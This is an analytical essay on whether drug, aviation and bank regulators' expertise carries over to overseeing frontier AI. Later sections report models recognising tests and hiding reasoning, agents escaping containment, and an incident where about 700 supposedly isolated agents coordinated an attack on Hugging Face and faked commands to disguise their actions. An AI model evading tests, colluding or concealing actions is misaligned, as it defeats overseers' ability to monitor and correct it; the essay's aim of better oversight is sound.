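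The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, examined the assumption in September 2019. It found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. The crews who experienced the real failure also faced a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, and didn't react as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots.

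The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. According to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency's own engineers didn't focus on MCAS because Boeing had presented it as a modification of an existing system, one that would rarely operate.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in October 2019 that extensive delegation need not reduce safety if the FAA stays properly involved. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS on the 737 MAX to assess Boeing's certification plans independently, and that Boeing's documents didn't evaluate MCAS as a complete function. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, and called for more attention to human factors, the study of how people interact with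 machines.

Some of the failure came from missing information, so not all of this is evidence about expertise. Boeing first let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that it would work at low speed. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the low-speed change but that key certification engineers didn't. The congressional investigators found that Boeing hadn't told the FAA about the slow reaction in the simulator. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials responsible for pilot training, though a jury acquitted one of the two in 2022.

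Commercial pressure is a separate cause from entrenchment. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. An employee who saw a danger and kept quiet under pressure had sound judgement but too little protection to speak up.

Engineers at Boeing and the FAA assumed that crews would promptly recognise and correct the fault, although the function was new, the pilots' manual didn't describe it and the tests had left out the other alarms. This assumption was standard in certification and had worked for years on earlier aircraft. It fits Dane's account of a stable belief that experts keep using after conditions change.

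This is still weak evidence that long experience made any particular engineer inflexible. The assumption was also in the FAA's written guidance, so an engineer could follow it without much thought. And nobody gave the same documents to newcomers, who might have accepted them just as readily. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Not to Organize In-House Experts* concludes instead that Boeing organised its experts badly, but its interviews took place at another aeronautical organisation.

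### Experts who adapt

The Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki argued in the 1980s that expertise can develop in two ways. As The Innovation Show's *The Curse of Expertise* summarises it, routine experts are precise and efficient in stable conditions but struggle when the context shifts. Adaptive experts can apply their knowledge in new situations because they have learned through variety, difficulty and some failure.

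Adaptive experts understand why a procedure works, so they can tell when it won't. A certification engineer with routine expertise knows that an assessment may rely on pilots to correct a certain kind of fault. An adaptive engineer also knows that this makes sense only if the pilots can recognise the fault, and so asks what else will be happening in the cockpit. At an AI office, the adaptive engineer would be more likely to ask whether the people supervising an AI agent could notice a mistake in time to stop it.

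The distinction would help an employer only if the employer could identify adaptive experts in advance. Calling people adaptive because they coped with a change does not explain why they coped. Varied experience is a plausible sign of adaptability, but the evidence is thinner than the idea's popularity suggests. Dane's version is a proposal, and the chess study found that greater skill gave protection but did not test variety. In the tax study, supplying several examples helped students but not the most experienced practitioners, so variety may help less once a habit has formed.

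The evidence is better for variety within a group. *When Experts Become Liabilities* (Almandoz and Tilcsik, 2016) followed 1,307 US community banks from 1996 to 2012. In the full sample, the proportion of bankers on a board was not clearly related to the bank's survival. But among banks that were growing fast, lending in unusual markets or facing intense local competition, those with a higher proportion of bankers on the board were more likely to fail.

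The researchers also interviewed 73 community bank chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants, according to IESE's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016). The three explanations they suggest are entrenchment, overconfidence, and other directors' reluctance to challenge the experts. The failure figures don't show how much each contributed. Banks with risky plans might also have recruited more bankers, in which case the plans caused the failures.

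Almandoz and Tilcsik recommend that banks balance the experts on their boards with people from other professions, especially under uncertainty, rather than avoid experts. Most of the boards they studied had at least two bankers among about ten directors. An AI office always works under great uncertainty, so it would be unwise to staff a whole team with former bank examiners, however good each one was.

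### Noticing anomalies in an unfamiliar field

Klein points out that real experts notice abnormal cases, and within an expert's own field this is a strong reply to worries about rigidity. A fire commander who expects the crew's water to cool a room will notice if the room stays hot, and can order everyone out before understanding why.

To notice an anomaly, people need to have an expectation about what is normal, look at the information that contradicts it, and treat the mismatch as important. Newcomers to a field have few reliable expectations, while veterans of another field bring many that may be wrong. A system that gives different answers to the same question looks defective to a certification engineer, although language models ordinarily do this. The same engineer might skim past a log entry in which an agent opens a file about how its test is scored, because reading files is part of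 the agent's job.

Wrong expectations also affect what people look at. The economic theory in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* assumes that people neglect information that seems irrelevant under their mistaken view of the world. They may never discover the mistake unless the information they do consider reveals it. A bank examiner who believed that an AI company's risks show up in its finances could study the accounts for years without learning otherwise, because the accounts might look fine until a disaster. The theory also offers a reason why organisations benefit from newcomers, who haven't yet learned what to ignore.

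It should be easier for regulators to notice that a whole field is unfamiliar than to spot one odd case within it, and that alone could make them cautious. The unfamiliarity is probably easiest to notice when the material looks strange. Most bank examiners will realize they need help with a page of computer code, but they may not realize it when reading the minutes of an AI company's risk committee, even if the committee is discussing something no bank has ever faced. An office can make surprises easier to see by asking recruits to write down what they expect before they read a test result, so that there is a record of a wrong prediction even if nothing felt unusual.

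### Judging outside one's field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gave the name "epistemic trespassers" to people who are competent in one field but pass judgement on questions in another where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease, against the view of medical researchers.

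In Ballantyne's account, trespassers may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. They often know enough to feel confident but too little to see that their confidence is misplaced. The studies of overclaiming after introductory courses are consistent with this.

Ballantyne pays particular attention to questions that need evidence or skills from more than one field. Whether a safety case justifies releasing a model is such a question. A drug reviewer who settled it alone would be trespassing, and so would a machine-learning researcher with no experience of how companies present unwelcome results to officials.

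A trespasser can reply that their skills carry over. Ballantyne accepts that this is sometimes true but wants evidence, since research on transfer gives little reason to assume it. A former drug reviewer could supply such evidence for some tasks, for example by finding test runs that a developer had left out of a practice file. The reviewer would find it much harder to show skill at predicting what a model will do after release.

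Ballantyne advises being more modest and working with people from the other fields. This is harder to follow in AI than in medicine, where Pauling could have deferred to doctors with results from clinical trials. Machine-learning researchers know far more than regulators about how models work, but neither group has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. A regulator should defer to the researchers about how a test works, but needn't defer when they say that a catastrophe is unlikely. The regulator can ask about the basis for that estimate without claiming to have a better one.

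## Judging test results and safety arguments

Several of regulators' habits for checking evidence will probably carry over to AI largely intact, because they depend little on knowledge of drugs or aircraft. Nobody has tested regulators on AI evidence, so this prediction is based on the similarity of the tasks.

A drug reviewer asks early on who ran a test and who chose the measure of success. A company that did both may have picked a measure it expected to do well on. The same is true of an AI developer that designs an evaluation, runs it on its own model and grades the answers. Paying an outsider to do the evaluation doesn't necessarily help, because evaluators may face conflicts of interest when developers pay them (Dave, Truong and colleagues, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026). A reviewer doesn't need to know any machine learning to ask who had the power to hold back an unfavourable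 result.

Reviewers also want to see the plan before the results. Someone who checks 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug at the usual significance threshold will find about one apparent effect by chance. For an AI evaluation, the plan would fix the questions, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the score that counts as dangerous. Without a plan, a developer whose model scores 22% can decide afterwards that only scores of 30% or more count as dangerous.

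Missing data matters just as much. Attempts in an AI test can crash, run out of time or end in a refusal, much as patients drop out of a clinical trial. Suppose a developer reports that a model failed all 60 tasks in a test of hacking ability, but the logs show 100 tasks, 40 of which the model refused to try. Those refusals are evidence about the model's safeguards, but they don't show that it would be unable to do the tasks if an attacker found a way round the safeguards.

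Drug reviewers also know that when a company wants to show that its drug is no worse than an older one, sloppy measurement can help the company by making the two drugs look alike. They therefore ask whether the trial could have detected a difference. Tests for dangerous abilities have the same weakness, because the developer hopes to find nothing. An experienced reviewer would ask the developer to run the test on a model already known to have the ability. If the test doesn't detect the ability in that model, it is too weak to provide reassurance about a new one.

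### A heart drug and an AI benchmark

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) give the examples of tumour growth in cancer and a blood sugar measure in diabetes. They report that in some areas of medicine the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on surrogates, which produce results much sooner than counting deaths would.

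A surrogate measure can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors treated the extra beats as a surrogate for the risk of death and prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, on patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, more than double the rate among those taking a placebo (26 of 743).

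The extra beats did predict death, but a surrogate is a safe guide only if a treatment that changes it also changes the outcome, without causing serious harm in some other way. An AI benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, raises the same problem. The table compares the heart drugs with an invented benchmark of 500 harmful requests, scored by the share a model refuses.

| | Heart drug | AI model |
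|---|---|---|
| Claim | The drug prevents sudden death | The model won't help criminals |
| Proxy | Fewer extra heartbeats | More refusals on the benchmark |
| Why people trusted the proxy | Patients with fewer extra beats lived longer | Earlier models that refused more requests also helped fewer criminals |
| How the proxy can mislead | The drug suppresses extra beats but causes more dangerous rhythms | Training teaches the model to refuse familiar wording but not new wording |
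| A more direct check | Randomise patients and count deaths | Have skilled testers write new requests, then track misuse after release |

A drug reviewer would know to ask whether improving the proxy has ever improved the outcome, but wouldn't know how far to discount the benchmark score. In medicine, researchers can compare surrogates with outcomes across many past trials. The outcome in the heart trial was death, which is easy to count, and enough patients died to settle the question within months. Overseers can count some kinds of AI misuse, but they have no comparable record for catastrophes.

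### Whether AI tests predict behaviour in use

Benchmark scores can rise without a matching gain in real performance. Dave and colleagues cite documented cases of contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data, and of developers manipulating public leaderboards. In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a model on a popular leaderboard before one release.

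Picking the best-scoring of many versions of a model inflates the score even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer gives 27 equally good versions a 400-question test, and each version's true average is 50%. Luck typically moves each score by about 2.5 percentage points, so the best of the 27 scores will be about 5 points too high on average. Drug reviewers know this problem from companies that run several trials and publicise the best one.

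Dave and colleagues studied an obvious remedy, keeping the questions secret, by simulating a market of AI developers, users, funders and regulators. Replacing public benchmarks with partly secret ones narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation can only suggest what might happen in a real market, but it gives a reviewer some reason not to treat secrecy as proof of a good test.

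Tests can also miss harms to people they don't represent. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers test models as if every user were a typical adult. In 2021, for example, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. The paper notes that testing teams consist mostly of technical professionals, who may not foresee how a child or a confused older person would respond. Drug reviewers check for a similar problem when a company tests a drug on healthy adults and wants to sell it to everyone.

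Williams and Scurrell collected incidents, which can show that tests missed something but not how often tests are accurate. Measuring accuracy would require comparing many models' safety test results before release with their behaviour afterwards, and few such comparisons exist.

### What drug review takes for granted

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs and ask whether frontier AI meets them. They are writing about institutions, but individual reviewers who have always worked under these conditions may have habits that depend on them.

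Regulators can apply their experience of judging test results to AI only if they can identify the product that was tested. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so a reviewer can pool evidence from laboratories, trials and thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell explain that many people can modify an AI model by training it further or building software around it, and that either can change its risks. A reviewer who pools ten reports on "the same model" may therefore be mixing evidence on several different systems. To avoid this, the reviewer needs to know which version, tools, instructions and safeguards each test used. Drug reviewers already make a similar check when they confirm that the tablets in a trial match those the factory will sell.

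Drug reviewers are also used to dealing with one identifiable firm, the sponsor, which prepares the application and has staff dedicated to answering their questions. Frontier models have well-known developers too, but other businesses build products on those models and may choose the safeguards. These businesses often know little about how the developer trained and tested the model. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can alter it. A reviewer who questions only one company may therefore get an honest answer that covers only part of the system.

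Approval also requires methods that measure risk. Drug reviewers look for liver damage because many drugs strain the liver, and they know from long experience which measurements warn of it. They can go through a list of known harms and estimate how likely each one is. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this is possible for frontier AI, since some harms have unknown probabilities and people have not yet imagined others. They mention the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to believe that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. A reviewer who checks every known harm and finds none may therefore be too confident that the system is safe.

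Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can reveal harms that a standard list would miss. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that estimate how a financial firm would cope with a crisis. Both methods tend to cover only the problems people have thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A bank examiner who remembers this may be quicker than a drug reviewer to ask what a red team left out, though nobody has compared the two professions on this.

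Drug reviewers can spot missing studies because a company has to register a new drug with the FDA before testing it on people in the United States. The agency therefore knows which drugs companies are studying and can ask what became of a trial. An AI developer can run thousands of tests without telling anyone. If it shares three reassuring reports, an overseer can't tell whether they are the only three or the best three of 300. The habit of looking for missing studies is useful in overseeing AI only if the overseer can see the developer's logs.

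The FDA gets less information once a drug is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (31%). AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the agency's power is greatest before approval and drops significantly afterwards. A former FDA regulator who oversees AI but can't block a release may therefore find it harder to obtain data than they did at the FDA.

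Finally, drug development is observable. Reviewers rarely have to worry that a company is secretly using an unapproved drug, and a drug that fails in trials usually does no harm on the shelf. But an unreleased AI model can cause harm if staff use it carelessly or a thief copies it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, where outsiders would know little about them. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. A reviewer who assumes the public faces no risk until release will start looking too late.

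Carpenter and Ezell leave open whether these problems are permanent. The 1906 US drug law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market but not approve them before sale, and Congress didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1962. They think the greatest obstacles for AI are the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. New reporting laws may help with enforcement, but regulators still have to know which signs in the reports matter.

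### Assumptions likely to mislead

Regulators tend to assume that a product stays the same after testing. This assumption is unsafe for AI because, as Ball observes, developers adjust their models almost weekly. Even an unaltered model can become more dangerous if someone gives it better tools or finds a new way to use it. An overseer needs to decide in advance which changes make an old test result invalid.

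It is also risky to assume that harm rises smoothly with exposure, because AI harm can rise much more suddenly as systems improve. A drug that harms 2 in 1,000 patients will harm about 20 in 10,000, and a lower dose is usually safer. But suppose an AI agent must complete 20 steps in a row to break into a network. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it will succeed in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step it will succeed in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. These figures are invented and treat the steps as independent, but they show how a modest improvement between two versions could make a rare success common.

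A limited release is also less like a low dose than it seems. A thousand carefully chosen customers may reveal common faults, but they are unlikely to include the rare person who wants to cause a disaster. The harm this person could do may not show up until the developer opens the model to everyone.

Engineers can also wrongly assume that failures are random and independent. If two sensors each fail once in 10,000 flights for unrelated reasons, both will fail on the same flight about once in 100 million. A developer might use similar arithmetic in a safety case, arguing that the model refuses dangerous requests, a second model blocks any dangerous answers that get through, and staff catch the rest. If each layer misses 1 in 100, multiplying the miss rates gives an overall failure rate of one in a million.

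However, the second model may miss the same requests as the first because the developer trained both on similar data. If staff see only what the second model flags, they will miss those requests too. In the worst case, the failure rate is 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the rate given in the safety case. Attackers make the problem worse by looking for failures and reusing any they find.

Certification engineers know to look for shared causes of failure, such as one power supply feeding two sensors. They could usefully ask a developer what its safeguards have in common. But they would need a machine-learning specialist to judge whether two models are different enough to count as separate safeguards.

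Regulators may find it hardest to give up the assumption that the tested object doesn't react to being tested. Drug trials often hide who is taking the drug from patients and doctors, whose expectations can affect the results, but the drug itself can't detect that it is in a trial. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell mentioned the concern that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests but not in use. Developers and outside evaluators have since reported that frontier models can often recognise a test.

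Overseers can sometimes learn how a model interprets a test by reading its written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. This doesn't prove that any particular model is deceiving its testers. But good behaviour in a test deserves less trust than a drug reviewer would naturally give it, and nobody knows how much less.

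Some regulators have faced a product that could recognise tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. The deception came to light after researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road. An emissions inspector might therefore be quick to ask an AI developer for evidence from ordinary use. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the tests, so investigators could look for it. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can find out simply by reading its weights.

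### How sector regulators have adapted to AI

Regulators have had to revise some of these assumptions for AI products in their own industries. Makers of AI medical devices want to keep improving their software, and this is difficult for an agency that approves a fixed product. The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), the agency authorises certain changes when it first reviews a device, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new application.

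A predetermined change control plan should describe the changes a manufacturer intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA reissued its final guidance on these plans as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance also explains which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A plan for software that finds tumours in scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from a new scanner, provided that its accuracy on a fixed set of scans doesn't fall.

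Reviewers have had limited practice with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes research that found most makers of AI devices weren't using them from 2023 to 2025. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring them after release.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been developing its guidance on machine learning in stages. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) describes the agency's three levels of machine learning, which differ in how much they leave to people. The agency published guidance for Level 1 in December 2021 and a draft that added Level 2 in February 2023. It planned to publish guidance for Level 3, in which machines act without human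 intervention, in 2028. In November 2025 the agency made its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI.

The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A certification engineer can keep many familiar habits with a fixed system, because the version in flight is the same one that passed the tests.

Bank supervisors have the longest experience with models, because banks have used statistical models for decades to predict losses and decide who gets a loan. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their 15-year-old guidance with a new version, issued as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. It also recommends comparing a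 model's outputs with what later happens. For instance, a bank that predicts a 3% default rate can wait a year and count the defaults.

But the agencies left generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents out of the new guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's notice to banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), calls these systems "novel and rapidly evolving" and says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI. People with long experience of supervising models evidently didn't think they could simply extend their principles to the newest kind. They didn't reject the principles either, since the guidance still tells banks to work out suitable controls for whatever it leaves out.

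Bank examiners couldn't wait for a settled answer. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 examiners were asking about AI in every routine examination, including whether a bank could shut a system down in an emergency. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the state regulators' association published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. The same month, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

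The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners issued on 4 November, mainly concerns generative AI and agents. It suggests that controls should depend on the possible consequences of a failure, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also suggests that banks reassess a system after a material change, adapt their checks to models that suppliers update continuously, and watch for rare harmful events as well as average performance. The framework creates no enforceable standards, and it is too new for anyone to know whether it improves examiners' judgement.

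### From narrow products to frontier models

These examples show that experienced regulators can stop assuming that a product will stay the same and still keep their standards of evidence. A frontier AI overseer could, like the FDA, agree with a developer in advance on which changes need new tests and what results would be acceptable. Giving a model new tools or removing a safeguard might require a new evaluation.

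They show much less about whether regulators can judge a frontier model's overall risk. Software that looks for tumours has a single purpose, and doctors can check its answers against biopsies, whereas a frontier model has countless uses, many of which the developer never planned. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review is easiest to apply to particular uses of AI. It says that identifying every possible harm from the underlying general-purpose models in advance may be intractable, and suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a more useful comparison for those models.

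A change plan works for a medical device because the manufacturer can say roughly what a change will do. A frontier developer can specify in advance which tests it will run, but not which abilities those tests will reveal. The OCC's approach is similarly limited, because it suits a bank that can reduce the consequences of failure by deciding which accounts an agent may touch, whereas a frontier developer's customers make many of the decisions about what an agent can access. Access limits can also fail, as some agents have already broken out of test environments that were supposed to contain them.

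A reviewer who has worked on AI devices is probably better prepared for AI oversight than one who has reviewed only conventional drugs, because the device reviewer has had to decide when an old test result still applies. An employer could ask candidates to describe a product that changed after approval and explain which evidence they stopped relying on and why.

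## Judging companies and investigating incidents

Regulators have never approved anything like a frontier model, but the companies that build them are more familiar. These companies have managers under pressure to sell, records of who decided what, and employees who disagree with the decisions. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told US senators that he resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely. Bank examiners know how to question former employees like him. Judging companies therefore looks like the skill that carries over most directly to regulating AI, although nobody has measured how well it does.

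### Finding out who can stop a release

Suppose a developer's policy lets its head of safety block a new model. An experienced examiner would ask for the minutes and messages about the last five releases, and look for a time when the head of safety objected. The examiner would then interview the head of safety, the product manager and a junior engineer separately, ask each of them who could have stopped the latest release, and compare the answers. Finally, the examiner would check whose approval the release system requires. If it doesn't require approval from the head of safety, that person may not be able to block a release in practice.

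All of this takes access to documents and staff, but no knowledge of neural networks. Bank examiners get that access because they can escalate from a request to a written commitment from the board and then to a formal order. In the worst cases, regulators can remove senior managers or end the bank's deposit insurance. Much of the skill is choosing the mildest step that will work while keeping records that would justify a harsher one.

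AI overseers can often take only mild steps. A Senate subcommittee invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a hearing on AI agents in September 2026, but he declined, according to its chairman, Josh Hawley (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A former examiner used to managers answering every question may need to learn to get information from people who are free to refuse.

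### How well examiners judge banks

Examiners' ratings identify banks that are about to fail, but that doesn't show how much a rating depends on the individual examiner. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) separated the examiner's influence from the bank's, using 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. Each state's examiners rotate among its banks, so chance largely decides which examiner a bank gets. The economists confirmed that tougher examiners weren't getting weaker banks.

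Researchers predicted each bank's rating from its accounts and called the difference between the actual and predicted ratings the examiner's discretion. If one examiner's ratings are usually harsher than predicted and a colleague's are usually milder, the difference probably comes from the examiners rather than the banks. Psychologists call such unwanted variation between people's judgments "noise".

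The noise was large enough to affect banks' supervision and behavior. In simulations, differences between examiners gave a bank that deserved a 2 a 4.2% chance of getting a 3 or worse at each examination, and a 5.0% chance of getting a 1. A 3 brings much stricter supervision. A rating one point harsher, purely because of the examiner, led a bank to raise its main capital ratio by 1.79 percentage points within a year and cut its loan growth by nearly 10 points.

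Much of the disagreement came from how examiners combined the six parts of the rating. Management quality carried 49% of the weight on average, compared with 15% for the quality of the bank's assets and 12% for its capital. Yet management was one of the parts that the bank's accounts explained least well, so it left the most room for personal impressions. It carried 37% more weight in the harshest quarter of ratings than in the most lenient quarter. Two examiners could therefore agree on every part and still give the bank different overall ratings. Bonner's newer auditors differed in a similar way, with each consistently applying a different set of weights.

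Examiners' discretion also predicted whether a bank's existing loans would get worse over the next quarter, an outcome the new rating could hardly have affected. The ratings predicted deterioration better than a simple formula based on the accounts did. Examiners noticed something that the formula missed, so C in the lens model was above zero. Goldberg's clinicians, by contrast, predicted less accurately than simple formulas.

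But examiners who departed furthest from the formula predicted no better than their colleagues. When the economists kept the examiners' scores for each part but cut the weight on management to 29%, the resulting ratings predicted loan problems slightly better than the actual ones. The actual ratings were better at predicting the bank's next rating, though that may be because the next examiner had seen the previous rating. The current version of the paper, *Weighted Noise*, adds that machine-learning models beat the ratings at narrow forecasting tasks but don't reproduce examiners' overall assessments.

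These results have two limits when applied to AI. No two lead examiners rated the same bank at the same time, so the study infers disagreement from averages over many banks. It also leaves out the largest banks, which don't rotate examiners in the same way. Frontier developers are more like those banks than like small lenders, since there are few of them and each needs a lot of attention. With so few companies, an AI office could ask two examiners to judge the same developer independently and measure directly how much they disagree.

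### What examiners learn on site

Much of what bank examiners conclude could be predicted from outside the bank. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 US bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, from 2005 to 2023. A model using earlier ratings, financial figures and market data explained 70–80% of the variation in examiners' ratings.

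The rest seems to depend partly on access. Ratings departed further from the model's predictions when examiners visited in person, but mainly at privately held firms, about which the public knows less. Examiners based at least 50 miles away stayed closer to the predictions. Each difference was small, about 0.03 of a rating grade, or 12–15% of the average departure.

The economists read this pattern as a sign that examiners pick up private information. It could also arise because meeting managers in person gives examiners more chances to be charmed or annoyed by them. When examiners were more lenient than predicted, the banks later had slightly more bad loans. They should have had fewer if the leniency had reflected hidden strengths. The economists suggest that leniency encourages banks to take risks, though some lenient ratings may have been mistaken.

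Strictness also changed over time, regardless of the examiner. It was lowest during the global financial crisis, peaked in 2014 and fell again before the bank failures of 2023. An examiner who moved to an AI office during a lenient period might bring that period's standards without realising it.

Outsiders can't see much of what matters at an AI developer, including unreleased models and the logs of internal tests. Privately held banks are similarly opaque. Visits to either should therefore be more useful than visits to a company that publishes detailed accounts. For AI developers, this is an inference from banking, and it holds only if the visitor can interpret what they see.

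### Constant supervision or empty ritual

One reason to keep officials in close contact with AI developers all year is the access it gives them. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law forbidding certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level. They would begin by spreading good practice between companies. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

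Supporters of continuous supervision argue that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules, and that companies find it harder to prepare for officials who may ask about anything than for a predictable test. Developers also use powerful models internally, when no product is awaiting approval. Continuous supervision is expensive, but only a handful of companies would need it.

Something similar has been tried once, without legal powers. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that, for risks from misbehaving models, periodically assessing a whole company looks much more promising than assessing one model when it is publicly released.

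Sceptics doubt that safety practices from older industries will work in AI. People understand aviation and much of medicine well enough to write checklists of steps that prevent harm, but nobody can write such a list for frontier AI. A company forced to adopt expensive procedures that don't suit its work may comply only superficially, and its staff may learn that skipping a step has no consequences. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a related process the "normalisation of deviance". In her study of the space shuttle Challenger, she described how engineers and managers came to accept damage to the rocket seals because earlier flights had survived it.

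Supporters can answer that supervisors, unlike written rules, can drop a requirement that turns out to be useless. Supervisors can also check whether a procedure has become a ritual by asking when it last changed a decision. If a safety committee has approved 40 releases without delaying or altering any of them, it deserves a closer look. A supervisor could also run a drill by arranging for a fake record of a misbehaving agent to enter the developer's monitoring system, then timing how long the alarm takes to reach someone who can shut the agent down.

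Sceptics can reply that discretion is useful only to people who know what good risk management looks like. Bank examiners had decades of failures to learn from, yet they rated Silicon Valley Bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 while recording its weaknesses, and downgraded it only in 2022. AI supervisors have less history to learn from. If they can't judge the risk itself, they may end up assessing the risk committee's paperwork instead. Wills accepts that officials may defer too much to companies that know more and pay more. Long contact could make this worse, since device inspectors' verdicts stopped predicting recalls when the inspectors returned to the same plant.

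Even sceptics tend to accept that AI companies could copy aviation's habit of reporting mistakes without fear and its training of junior crew to challenge a captain. These practices depend on how people treat one another, so they require little knowledge of what can go wrong with an AI model. Drawing up a fixed list of hazards requires a great deal of that knowledge, and people are much more likely to end up following the list by rote. Supervision seems likely to work better than importing aviation's procedures whole, provided the supervising office rotates its staff and keeps checking whether its demands change anything.

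### Securing the evidence

Regulators also judge companies after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour, and two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

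The investigators were AI researchers, so their work doesn't show how a regulator would have performed. But much of what they did would be familiar to an accident investigator or an auditor.

Air accident investigators first secure the flight recorders, which are armoured and hold data that pilots can't edit. At OpenAI, some agents may have been able to alter the evidence about themselves. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that held it. METR thinks the agents probably left the board alone but couldn't rule out changes. About 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained faked commands, in which an agent had disguised what it was running. The fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. An AI overseer has to start preserving evidence before an incident, by making developers keep logs where agents can't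 write to them.

The investigators also asked who had chosen the files. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that had used the board without attacking anyone. After METR pointed out the limits of the data, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Auditors do much the same when they trace a sample of deliveries to the accounts to check for missing sales.

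### Reconstructing events and causes

The transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. METR estimated those times and checked its method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI could retrieve. In the estimated timeline, an agent set up the main board on the evening of 8 July, the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and activity wound down after many agents stopped on 12 July.

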